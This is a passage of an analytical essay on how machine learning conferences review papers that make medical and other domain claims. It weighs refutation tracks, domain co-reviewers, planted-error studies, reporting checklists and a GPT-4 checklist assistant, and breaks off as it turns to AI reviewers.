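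The board was right that a proof or an experiment can be sound even if a reference is not, but this defence is weaker for domain claims. If the sepsis paper states that doctors record the diagnosis promptly, a reference may be the only support it offers, and a reviewer without clinical training has little else by which to judge the claim. A conference would also find a domain error much harder to deal with than an invented reference, because somebody would first have to show that the claim was wrong.

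### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, starting with a pilot. These tracks would publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier conference papers, including papers whose results can be reproduced but whose assumptions or conclusions are wrong. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important, and whether it addresses the original paper's central claims. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

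They consider three objections:

- Conferences already accept important critiques in their main tracks. Schaeffer and colleagues agree, and note that one even won an award, but they argue that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't know, or are connected with the authors of that work.
- The track could encourage petty or hostile submissions. They expect the reviewing criteria to prevent most of these.
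- A refutation can itself be wrong. They mention a critique whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments, and suggest several rounds of discussion with the original authors.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already invites reproducibility studies, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has its own conference, but Schaeffer and colleagues think the large conferences would give critics more visibility. The "Negative Results" type at NeurIPS is a label for main-track papers, not a separate track for criticism.

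A refutations track would probably help most with famous papers. Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to consider how influential the criticised work is, so a critique of an ordinary application paper might not qualify. A physician who objected to the antibiotic orders would also have to write a full conference paper, and the reviewers might again be machine learning researchers who could not judge the medical point. A short letter to a clinical journal would take less work, and its editor could send it to another physician. But journals usually publish letters only about their own articles, so the physician could probably do this only if the sepsis paper had appeared in that journal.

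## Would domain co-reviewers catch more errors?

A domain co-reviewer for the sepsis paper would be a physician who joins its machine learning reviewers. If that physician noticed the antibiotic orders, they could object before the area chair decides, rather than only write a critique after publication. How much this would help depends partly on how many errors expert reviewers find.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

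In a planted-error study, researchers insert known errors in a manuscript and count how many each reviewer reports. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, has run at least two such studies with its own reviewers. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly.

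For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors. They most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial divides patients between treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

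After the first paper, some of the reviewers attended a training course or worked through a self-taught package. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review in the life sciences, both groups found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will find most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context.

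These were medical reviewers reading medical papers, so knowing the field did not make them thorough. But the planted errors concerned research methods, and a physician might be more likely to catch a false statement about how doctors treat sepsis.

The counts may also understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, reviewed a paper with eight planted errors, unaware that it was part of a *BMJ* experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering a fuller list, which the journal never requested. Such a reviewer would score three out of eight, even though the review gave the editor enough to make a decision.

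Reviewers also differed a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, reports that the number of major errors they found in Schroter and colleagues' first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 at most, so some must have been considerably more skilled or more patient than others.

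Suppose a typical domain reviewer finds 30% of serious errors. Two together would find 51% (1 − 0.7²) if they miss errors independently, and fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. Adequate review requires a qualified reader to find serious errors more often than not, so one physician per paper might not be enough.

The effect on the whole process would be smaller still. Suppose, as before, that half of all serious domain errors reach a capable reader and that area chairs act on four findings in five. If each capable reader detects 30% of the errors they see, review stops 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 12% of all serious domain errors. One domain co-reviewer on every application paper would double that to 24%, and two would raise it to about 41%.

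### Adding a statistician at a medical journal

Medical journals have tested the reverse of what machine learning conferences need, by adding a methods expert to reviewers who already know the field. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish weekly. Each of 129 manuscripts went to two clinical reviewers, and about half also went to one of 39 statistical reviewers. The trial tested checklists at the same time. Two evaluators, who did not know which manuscripts a statistician had reviewed, scored each one before and after review. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180.

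The trial followed 115 papers to the end. Their average score at submission was 84.5. Papers with only clinical reviewers improved by about 4.6 points, and papers that also had a statistician improved by about 10.1, a difference of 5.5 points.

The published 95% confidence interval for this difference, from 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. Given the group sizes and the spread of the scores, it should run from roughly 3 to 8, which is still clearly above zero.

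Adding a statistician more than doubled the improvement, but 5.5 points is under 4% of the scale. The scale measures how well a paper reports its research, so a higher score does not mean that the conclusions were right. Papers in the statistician's group also had three reviewers instead of two, and Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reviewer, rather than the statistical expertise, may explain the gain. Expertise seems to have played a part, because the largest improvements on individual items were in quantitative methods, clear reporting of results and study design. But organisation and style also improved, and any careful reader can help with those.

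*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) searched for every randomised trial of ways to improve reviewing at biomedical journals. None of the 22 trials it found added a subject expert to a group of methods experts. Only two, both at *Medicina Clínica*, added a statistician. The earlier of these analysed 43 papers and found no significant effect on its main measure.

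Even so, many journals rarely use statistical reviewers. Hardwicke and Goodman (2020) surveyed the editors of 364 journals for *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* and got usable answers from 107. Of these, 23% had a statistician review every research article, while 34% did so for a tenth of their articles or fewer. In a similar survey in 1998, 33% of journals used statistical review for every article, so the practice does not seem to have spread. Statistical review is probably rarer than these figures suggest, because editors who value it may have been more likely to answer.

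Among editors at the 71 journals that used statistical reviewers for more than a tenth of articles, 73% said the statistician's review led to important changes at least half the time, and about half reported a delay of less than a week. A conference with a four-week reviewing period could probably absorb that delay.

Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone corrects it. Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study of an emergency medicine journal in which many errors that statisticians had flagged still appeared in print. Some authors said they had fixed an error when they had not, others ignored the comment, and sometimes the journal never passed it on. The journal then changed its procedures. A domain co-reviewer's objection could go unaddressed for the same reasons unless an area chair follows it up.

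### Reviewers who work on different topics

*Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (Goyal, Stelmakh et al., 2024) examined the mix of reviewers at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that received 4,991 papers and had 3,637 reviewers. It compared pairs of reviewers who had read the same paper. If researchers A and B and the physician had all reviewed the sepsis paper, A and B would be a pair with similar topics, and A and the physician a pair with different ones. Comparing the two pairs removes the influence of the paper itself. The analysis also adjusted for how closely each reviewer's earlier work matched the paper, and for seniority, location and other characteristics.

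Pairs of reviewers who worked on different topics covered more of the paper between them and repeated each other less. Pairs from different organisations also repeated each other less, but there was no evidence that they covered more. Pairs from different parts of the world showed neither effect.

This supports choosing reviewers with different knowledge, which the usual assignment formula does not reward. But Goyal and colleagues measured coverage, meaning how much of a paper's abstract reappeared in the reviews, in words or meaning, rather than how many errors the reviewers found. If the sepsis paper's abstract does not mention the antibiotic orders, a physician who wrote only about them would add almost nothing to coverage. The reviewers also came from ICML's ordinary pool, so "different topics" mostly meant different parts of machine learning.

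Goyal and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Abma-Schouten and colleagues that is closer to the case of a domain co-reviewer. It found that panels judging health research proposals raised a wider range of arguments when their members came from more varied backgrounds, such as medical practice, academia and policy. Most of the additional arguments were about the research's value to society.

None of these studies added domain co-reviewers to randomly chosen machine learning papers and counted the errors they caught. NeurIPS, which already runs randomised experiments on reviewing, could run such a trial. It would randomly assign a physician as a fifth reviewer to half of the medical papers and another machine learning reviewer to the rest. This would separate the effect of expertise from that of an extra reader, which Cobo and colleagues could not do. A separate panel of physicians would then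 determine which papers had serious domain errors.

About 800 medical papers could be enough for the trial. Suppose that one in five has a serious domain error, and that a machine learning reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing it and a physician has a 30% chance. These figures are invented for illustration. Five machine learning reviewers would then catch the error 23% of the time, and four plus a physician would catch it 43% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 80 flawed papers in each group, or 160 of the 800.

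### Conferences that look beyond machine learning

The Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference (MLHC) already has clinical reviewers, who must hold an MD or be MD–PhD students, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. They complement machine learning reviewers, who usually need at least one paper as first or last author. MLHC does not state how many clinicians review each paper or how much their reviews count.

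MLHC asks clinical reviewers to evaluate the clinical relevance, feasibility and potential impact of the research. A physician following these instructions might agree that hospitals want earlier warnings of sepsis and could run the model, without looking at its inputs. MLHC could easily also ask reviewers whether the labels and inputs mean what the authors think they mean. The MD requirement does not guarantee the right specialty either, since a dermatologist would qualify to review a sepsis paper.

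CHIL, the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning, promised in its 2024 rules that each paper would have at least three reviewers, all experts in a sub-discipline chosen by the authors, but it did not require any of them to be clinicians. The chairs who made the decisions considered the reviewers' comments and their separate ratings of confidence and expertise. NeurIPS and ICML combine the two in a single confidence score.

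A flawed dataset can remain influential even at a specialist venue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues presented their work on hidden stratification, including the chest drains, at CHIL. Four years later, CHIL's call for papers gave the 2017 CVPR paper on the chest X-ray collection as an example of work that would suit its applications track. The MICCAI papers that did not assess how much their performance varied suggest that specialist venues also miss general errors.

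In 2021, Machine Learning for Health (ML4H), another specialist meeting, matched authors and reviewers by the topic areas they listed. It did not set a minimum number of clinicians either. ML4H asked reviewers to work towards a consensus and warned that reviewers who disagreed with the majority might have their reviews count for less if they did not justify their position. That rule is sensible, but a physician who is the only reviewer to see a problem will start in the minority and have to justify their position more than the others.

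AAAI has a special track for papers on AI for social impact, in areas such as healthcare, climate and justice. In its call for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) lists criteria that differ from those of the main track. One is engagement with existing research, including research outside computer science. A paper that entirely ignores work from other fields should get no more than "fair" on that criterion. The call does not mention domain reviewers. A computer scientist could see that the sepsis paper cites clinical journals, but might not notice that it overlooks a study of doctors' delays in recording the diagnosis.

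Bryan Wilder, one of the track's two program co-chairs, has also argued for sending some papers elsewhere. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) think that an application field's own venues can best review papers that contribute mainly to that field, such as a validated clinical prediction model. They think machine learning venues should welcome papers that draw general lessons from using machine learning in practice. Under this division, conferences would no longer have to review some of the claims they are worst at judging. But the sepsis paper offers a new network as well as a clinical tool, so it would probably still go to a machine learning conference, and clinical journals have trouble reviewing the machine learning half of such papers.

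### Ethics review as a template

A NeurIPS reviewer cannot have a physician write part of a review. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) forbids sub-reviewers, who write a review on behalf of the assigned reviewer, because the conference cannot properly check their conflicts of interest and they cannot take part in the discussion. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, also forbids reviewers from delegating.

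A formally invited external reviewer avoids both problems. NeurIPS's program chairs may also request additional reviews after the authors' first response, and the authors can reply to them. The rules therefore allow a domain review, even a late one, but do not require anyone to arrange it.

NeurIPS has a standing procedure for ethical questions. When a reviewer or area chair flags a paper, ethics reviewers join the people handling it and write comments. The authors can answer these comments, and the other reviewers and the area chair consider them. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds.

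Domain review could work the same way. A physician would comment on the sepsis paper's clinical claims without having to score its neural network, and the area chair would still judge the whole paper. Only papers with important domain claims would need the extra reviewer. Because the physician could not reject the paper, one person's strong views would be less likely to block it.

The ethics procedure also has a rule that would help sound papers if it were extended to domain questions. NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag an ethical concern for ethics review not to lower their score for it as well. Under an equivalent rule for domain questions, a reviewer who could not understand why the second sepsis team had excluded so many patients would ask a physician before lowering the paper's score.

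The weak point is relying on reviewers to flag papers for a domain expert. FAccT makes flagging easier by telling reviewers that they only need to judge whether an ethical concern deserves expert attention, not prove it. But a reviewer who sees nothing odd about antibiotic orders would not flag them. If the flag arrived with the first reviews, the physician would also have little time to assess the paper.

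Authors could solve both problems by listing, when they submit, the fields their main conclusions depend on. The sepsis team would list "intensive care", and the conference would look for a suitable reviewer at once. Some authors would list nothing to avoid scrutiny, so area chairs should be able to add fields themselves. NeurIPS could also automatically flag every Use-Inspired medical paper.

Another drawback of advisory comments is that an area chair can set them aside. NeurIPS already tells its senior area chairs that nobody may dismiss or ignore a review without a well-justified reason. If the same rule covered domain comments, and area chairs had to answer each serious one in the meta-review, they would at least have to explain why the antibiotic orders did not matter.

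### How many domain reviewers a conference would need

ICLR received 19,525 submissions in 2026. If 10% of them needed one domain review and each domain reviewer took three papers, the conference would need 19,525 × 0.1 / 3, or about 650 domain reviewers. That is 3.6% of the 18,054 reviewers it had. The 10% is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. Other assumptions matter just as much:

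| Arrangement | Domain reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| One domain review per paper | about 650 |
| Two domain reviews per paper | about 1,300 |
| One per paper, but only 53% of requests produce a review | about 1,240 |
| One per paper, only for papers that would otherwise be accepted | about 180 |

In Godlee and colleagues' study, 53% of reviewers replied. A conference that asked people before sending them papers should get a higher response rate.

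The last arrangement would require by far the least reviewing, because ICLR accepted only 5,355 papers. It would catch some wrong domain claims before publication, but it wouldn't help the second sepsis team, whose paper would be rejected before any physician saw it. To prevent both kinds of failure, conferences would have to send domain reviewers at least some of the papers that machine learning reviewers dislike. Borderline papers would be a reasonable place to start.

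A conference could also have enough domain reviewers overall but none for a particular paper. The 650 reviewers would have to include intensive-care physicians, structural chemists, lawyers from several countries and perhaps some reptile biologists.

### Why domain experts might not want to review

A physician gains little from reviewing for ICLR. Hospitals do not promote people for it, and the papers are long and full of unfamiliar methods. CHIL estimates that each paper takes a reviewer two to five hours, plus one or two for discussion, so three papers would take nine to 21 hours.

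Medical journals face the same problem with statisticians. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal*, a workshop summary, reports a shortage of them. Hardwicke and Goodman found that 55% of the 71 journals that regularly used statistical reviewers paid them. They explain that statisticians are in demand and are reviewing outside their own discipline, so they have less reason to do it for free. Both reasons apply to physicians reviewing for a machine learning conference. At $100 an hour (an invented rate), 650 domain reviewers would cost roughly $600,000 to $1.4 million, or $30 to $70 per submission. That is a lot of money, but a large conference could raise it through fees or sponsorship.

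Venues could also recruit domain reviewers from among submitting authors. ICML already requires most submissions to name one of their authors as a reviewer. If papers with important domain claims had to name a co-author from the field of application, the number of domain reviewers would grow with the number of papers that need them. If each reviewer took three papers, only one such paper in three would need to have a suitable co-author. However, the papers without one may be those that most need a domain reviewer.

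Conferences could also share reviewers. Hardwicke and Goodman suggest a central pool of vetted methods experts whose reviews could follow a manuscript to any journal. A similar pool of domain reviewers could serve NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If authors revised a rejected paper and sent it to another of these conferences, the domain reviewers' comments could go with it.

### What domain experts might get wrong

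Most physicians know little about machine learning, so they may not be able to tell whether a network's design is new, and they might mistake a routine procedure for a flaw. Their inexperience matters less if they comment only on domain claims. The legal reviewer at *PeerJ Computer Science*, for example, had no training in computer science but found the main problem with the court-prediction paper. The machine learning reviewers can correct physicians' misunderstandings about the network during the discussion.

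An area chair will find it harder to recognise a misunderstanding about medicine. Hardwicke and Goodman point out that statistical reviewers from outside a journal may have narrow or idiosyncratic preferences, and an editor without a statistician on the staff may be unable to tell whether the reviewers' requests are reasonable. In their survey, 56% of the journals that regularly used statistical reviewers chose them from the editorial team. The equivalent for a conference would be a few physicians, chemists and lawyers who serve as area chairs or advise them, and can settle such disputes.

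Experts may also defend the habits of their field. A physician could dismiss a sepsis model because it ignores the scoring sheet that every ward uses, even if the model works better than the sheet. Domain co-reviewers could then cause wrongful rejections, which they are supposed to prevent. The conference can reduce this risk by asking them to identify a specific claim, explain why it is wrong and say what evidence would change their mind. A reviewer could then object that the antibiotic order shows a doctor already suspected sepsis, but could not simply write that clinicians would never use the model.

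Finally, experts disagree, and a single co-reviewer may present one side of a dispute as settled fact. The radiologists in the CheXNet study often differed about which X-rays showed pneumonia, and chemists still dispute whether a disordered version of a crystal counts as a different material. A domain review form could include a question about whether most specialists would agree with each objection. If not, the authors should have to acknowledge the dispute, but the area chair shouldn't reject the paper for taking a side.

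An expert's silence is also weak evidence that a paper is correct. If a physician finds 30% of serious errors, they will miss the error in 70% of papers that contain just one. An area chair who read "no clinical concerns" as a guarantee could become more confident in the first sepsis paper.

### Machine learning researchers with domain experience

Rolnick and colleagues instead suggest using reviewers from machine learning who have worked in the relevant field. This would be easier to arrange, because these reviewers are already in the pool and have the usual reasons to review. They also understand the methods, and could probably explain to an area chair why the second sepsis team's 0.70 is better than it looks. They may well prevent wrongful rejections better than physicians, who would not know how reviewers usually compare scores.

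They are less certain to catch wrong domain claims. Dozens of teams published results on ChestX-ray14, and many members must have had years of experience with medical images, yet it took a radiologist to expose the dataset's faulty labels.

The two kinds of reviewer could work in sequence. A machine learning researcher with experience of hospital data would read the sepsis paper first and list the clinical questions that the result depends on, such as when staff order antibiotics and why the second team excluded certain patients. A physician would then answer those questions instead of reviewing the whole paper. Answering three such lists would take far less time than writing three full reviews, so each physician could cover more papers. The physician should still see the full list of inputs, in case the researcher missed the most important question.

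## Do reporting checklists improve the review of domain claims?

A physician can object to the sepsis paper's use of antibiotic orders only if the paper lists them among its inputs. Reporting guidelines are meant to make authors include such details. Each one lists the minimum information that one type of study must report for readers to understand what the researchers did and found. Medical researchers have had them since 1994, and the EQUATOR Network, which promotes them, lists more than 500.

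Developers of clinical guidelines usually review what published studies leave out, then ask experts to rate possible items over several rounds, and settle the final list at a meeting. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler process for a checklist that covers many fields. Its 19 authors, including Kapoor and Narayanan of the leakage survey, worked through the steps of a typical study and borrowed from three earlier checklists. They then discussed the draft online and removed items that would apply to few studies.

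A reporting checklist records what experts agree readers need to know. That agreement does not show that the items help reviewers find errors. Most guidelines have never even been tested to see whether they make papers more complete, as Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*.

### What the checklists cover

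NeurIPS has had a paper checklist since 2021, developed with dozens of machine learning researchers and experts in AI ethics (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists the 15 questions of the 2024 checklist. Most are about proofs, code, training details, error bars, computing resources, licences and ethics. The question closest to domain claims is whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The first sepsis team would answer "yes" in good faith. No question covers which patients the results apply to, or whether a diagnosis entry is a good marker of sepsis.

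REFORMS is a 32-item checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues explain that in research on machine learning methods, the claim is often about the performance itself, whereas a scientist has to connect the performance to a population outside the dataset. They therefore exclude the typical NeurIPS paper, although they think some items could help there too. The sepsis paper fits both categories because it presents a new network and a tool for hospitals.

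Clinical guidelines are more specific:

- TRIPOD+AI is for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated a 22-item list from 2015. The new list has 27 items and covers both older statistical methods and machine learning. Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who checked the chest X-ray labels, is one of its authors.
- STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as tests of a program that finds fractures. Authors have to describe the reference standard, which is the test or judgement that counts as the correct answer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), the AI version also emphasises where the data came from and how people labelled them.
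- CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of AI systems. It adds 14 items to the standard trial checklist, including the algorithm's version, the handling of input data and an analysis of errors, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026).
- TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts TRIPOD+AI to language models in healthcare. Authors answer only the items that fit their study design and task.

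Requiring a description of the reference standard would have been useful for ChestX-ray14. A team that tested a detector on that collection would have had to report that a program had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and many radiologists would have known to suspect errors in the labels.

### Five items applied to the sepsis paper

The most useful items make authors write down domain claims that they would otherwise leave unstated. The table applies three items from TRIPOD+AI and two from REFORMS to the first sepsis team's paper:

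| Item | The team's likely answer | What a physician could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and users (TRIPOD+AI) | To alert ward staff to patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed | The test should include only such patients |
| Why the data represent the population in the claim (REFORMS) | The records cover ordinary hospital admissions | They include patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis |
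| Definition of the outcome, and when it was assessed (TRIPOD+AI) | A sepsis diagnosis entered within the next day | Doctors may enter it hours after they first suspect sepsis |
| How and when each predictor was measured (TRIPOD+AI) | All before the twelve-hour mark, including antibiotic orders | An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection |
| Why each input is legitimate for the task (REFORMS) | The hospital has all of them when the model runs | That is not enough if the tool is for cases nobody has noticed |

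The team could give all five answers honestly and still have a worthless tool. But the answers put the intended use next to the antibiotic orders, which might otherwise appear only in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read. Some machine learning reviewers would then see the conflict themselves, and others might at least realise that they needed to ask a physician.

TRIPOD+AI has an item on the treatments patients had received and how the analysis handled them. But the item applies only "if relevant", and a team that does not see why antibiotics matter could decide that it isn't relevant.

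REFORMS would also help the second sepsis team. It requires a reason for every exclusion, so reviewers would see why the team left out patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. It requires authors to justify their baselines too, so the team could explain why its 0.70 is not comparable with the published 0.89. These explanations could prevent a wrongful rejection even if no physician reviewed the paper.

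### How completely papers follow guidelines

Most papers leave out much of what reporting guidelines require. Roberts and colleagues used CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging, to screen out the many deep learning papers on COVID-19 with incomplete descriptions. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021) also found poor reporting in cancer research. The problem is older than machine learning. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) cites two overviews of research on compliance with reporting guidelines in medicine, in which more than 85% of the studies found reporting inadequate.

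Machine learning conferences have had similar trouble with their own standards. Kapoor and colleagues describe an analysis of 400 papers from leading AI conferences in which no paper met all the reproducibility criteria. The papers typically met 20% to 30% of them.

One encouraging result is that the share of NeurIPS papers with code and data rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% in 2019, when the conference introduced an earlier checklist. Other changes between the two years may have contributed. Checking whether a paper comes with code is also much easier than judging whether a sentence adequately justifies an input.

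### Trials of checklists

Several biomedical journals have tested checklists in randomised trials. The simplest approach is to make authors fill one in. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For half of the 1,689 manuscripts, authors had to complete a checklist for ARRIVE, the guideline for reporting animal experiments, and give the page on which each item appeared. The other half went through the usual process. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

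Another approach is to remind reviewers what to check. Speich and colleagues ran two trials, one on reports of clinical trials at seven journals and one on plans for future clinical trials at *BMJ Open*. For half of the manuscripts, reviewers got an email asking them to check for ten important items that authors often omit.

The most demanding approach is to have a person check each manuscript against the guideline. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues tested this at *Medicina Clínica*, where an earlier trial had found no benefit from only suggesting guidelines to reviewers. A senior statistician wrote an additional review for about half of the papers, with an average of 13.5 requests for missing information. In Blanco and colleagues' trial at *BMJ Open*, a doctoral student who knew the guideline for clinical trials well compared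 the authors' checklist with the manuscript and asked them to add what was missing.

| Trial | Papers analysed | Measure | With the change | Usual process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | 672 | Median share of 38 subitems reported | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | 243 | Average share of 10 items reported | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial plans | 178 | Average share of 10 items reported | 46.1% | 45.6% |
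| Cobo and colleagues | 92 | Average gain in overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Blanco and colleagues | 24 | Average number of 8 items reported | 7.01 | 5.68 |

Requiring a checklist barely improved the reporting of animal research in a randomized trial at *PLOS ONE* by Hair and colleagues. No paper in either group reported everything, and only one of the 38 subitems improved significantly. The animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, were described in 74.1% of papers with the checklist and 52.1% without it. Manuscripts with checklists also spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Hair and colleagues mention better results at ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist mandatory at the first revision, but that study compared journals instead of assigning papers at random.

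Reminding reviewers did no better, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points for trial reports and −5.2 to 6.3 for trial plans. Even at the upper ends, a reminder would have added less than one of the ten items. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers are too busy for extra tasks or know the guidelines no better than authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for missing items that the authors then didn't supply.

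The two trials of individual checks had better results, but less clearly than Speich and colleagues imply in crediting both with a strong improvement. In the trial by Cobo and colleagues, the adjusted difference was 0.25 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), which could be due to chance. Four papers in the comparison group got the additional review by mistake. Grouping papers by the reviews they actually received gave a difference of 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63). Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with the journal's earlier one and found no significant effect.

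Blanco and colleagues found a clearer effect. After adjusting for how complete the papers were at the start, they found that authors reported 1.43 more of the eight items (0.31 to 2.58). But the trial had only 24 papers, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for the six that the journal rejected.

Each check took an average of 87 minutes. If 10% of ICLR's 19,525 submissions in 2026 had needed one, the checks would have taken about 2,800 hours. That is a fifth to a half of the 5,900 to 13,700 hours that the 650 domain reviewers in the earlier estimate would need. Checkers also don't need to be physicians, which makes them easier to recruit. A checker without medical training could make the sepsis team state when doctors ordered the antibiotics, but might not understand what the answer meant.

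In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) built guideline items into templates that authors could use from the first draft. They found no reliable evidence that the templates improved reporting.

All of these trials measured what the papers reported. Cobo and colleagues state that their scale rates the report, "not the quality of the research itself". None of the trials counted how many wrong claims reviewers found. A more complete paper should make errors easier to find, but how much easier is unknown.

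### A language model checks the checklist

If individual checks work, a language model could do them with little human effort. Goldberg and colleagues tried this at NeurIPS in 2024 with GPT-4, then a leading model. Authors could upload their paper before the deadline, and the model compared each checklist answer with the text and suggested improvements. Reviewers did not see the results.

The team received 234 submissions, including 40 second attempts, and 78 responses to a follow-up survey. Over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or checklist. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said the assistant was too strict. Authors who submitted twice usually wrote longer justifications the second time.

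These are opinions from volunteers, and there was no comparison group, so Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes. They also found that authors could cheat by having another AI program rewrite their justifications, which made the assistant significantly more lenient. A longer justification therefore does not necessarily mean a better paper.

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer mistakes, but this assistant checked only the NeurIPS questions, and none of them would have led it to check for the antibiotic orders. It also read only the first 15,000 words of very long papers, so it could have missed an appendix that listed the inputs. A similar assistant for TRIPOD+AI would be more useful for clinical papers.

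### Complete reports of wrong claims

A checklist can show that a paper describes its outcome, but not that the outcome is a good choice. Medical researchers use separate tools for that. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* also sets out plans for PROBAST-AI, a tool to help readers judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased. But such a tool depends on its user's knowledge. One question in the original PROBAST is whether all predictors are available when the model would be used. For the sepsis paper, a machine learning reviewer would answer "yes", since the antibiotic order exists at hour twelve.

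Authors can also report something false. The brain-recording paper described a filter by mistake, and a checklist item on data preparation would have recorded the same mistake. Authors may also fail to do what they promise. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors offered to share their data on request. In 1,669 cases (93%), they did not share it.

Conferences do not require papers to pass the checklist. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is "typically not grounds for rejection", and that authors generally deserve credit for being open about limitations. This is sensible because authors would otherwise have a reason to answer "yes" to everything. It also protects sound application papers, such as those whose authors cannot release patient records. But when an answer points to a serious flaw, the checklist helps keep the paper out only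 if a reviewer understands the flaw.

Defenders of reporting guidelines reply that someone other than a reviewer can find the error. One of the stated aims of REFORMS is to let independent scientists verify a result. Critics did this when they used shared data and code to find the errors in the brain-recording and civil-war papers. Similarly, a physician who reads the sepsis paper a year later can object to the antibiotic orders if the paper reports them.

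That is a good reason to require complete reporting, but it does not make the original review adequate. By then other teams may have used the result, and reviewers may have relied on it to reject the second team's paper.

### What conferences require in 2026

The NeurIPS handbook requires clinical papers to include only the general checklist, not to follow TRIPOD+AI or any other domain guideline. The NeurIPS guidance for Use-Inspired papers covers some of the same topics as these domain guidelines, but authors do not have to answer its questions item by item.

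Two other venues use general checklists. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires a reproducibility checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, has a checklist that covers experimental details, annotation and ethics approval.

Adding a full clinical guideline would burden authors. A sepsis paper that had to complete the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI would have 15 + 32 + 27 = 74 items, many of them overlapping. Hair and colleagues recommend focusing on a few important items. NeurIPS could add the five in the table above to the checklist for Use-Inspired papers. The checklist does not count towards the page limit, so authors would not have to cut anything else. The trials suggest that this would change little unless somebody read the answers, so the conference would also have to send them to a domain reviewer. A physician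 could read five short answers in a few minutes, whereas a full review would take hours.

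## Can AI reviewers supply the missing domain knowledge?

Even five short checklist answers are useful only if the conference can find a physician to read them. The conference wouldn't need to recruit a language model, which has been trained on much of the published medical, legal and scientific literature and can read a whole paper, including the appendix, in minutes. It could therefore check the domain claims in every submission, including claims that no reviewer would think to flag.

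AI review would also be cheap. In a trial at AAAI's 2026 conference, it cost less than $1 per paper. At that price, reviewing all of ICLR's 19,525 submissions would cost under $20,000, compared with at least $600,000 for the 650 paid domain reviewers in the earlier estimate.

### How much the models know

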